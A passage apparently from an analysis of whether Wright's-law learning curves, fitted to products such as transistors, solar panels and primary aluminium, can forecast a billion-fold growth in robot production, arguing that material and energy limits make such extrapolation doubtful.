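| Primary aluminium | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ammonia | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only eight of the 51 products grew by more than two orders of magnitude, and no forecast covered more than about five and a half orders. An earlier test by Alberth (2008) covered one to six doublings, at most a 64-fold increase. In that test, Wright's law performed far better than a simple time trend, whereas Lafond and colleagues found the two nearly equal.

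The two products that grew by nine orders of magnitude are poor guides to robots, because manufacturers got much of that growth by making transistors smaller. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year, while cumulative transistor output grew 58%, so the number of chips grew by only roughly four orders of magnitude. A robot that has to lift boxes cannot shrink like that, so a billion times as many robots would need close to a billion times as much material. Solar panels are a better comparison, but their recorded growth is three and a half orders of magnitude short of nine.

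The gap closes if growth is measured from the whole machine stock. Forethought's energy limits allow that stock to grow by only three or four orders of magnitude, which solar panels and hard disks have already exceeded. But those products grew inside an economy that supplied their metal, buildings and power. The record for primary aluminium, which machines and power lines need in bulk, covers 39 years and one and a half orders of magnitude of growth, with a learning rate of 13%.
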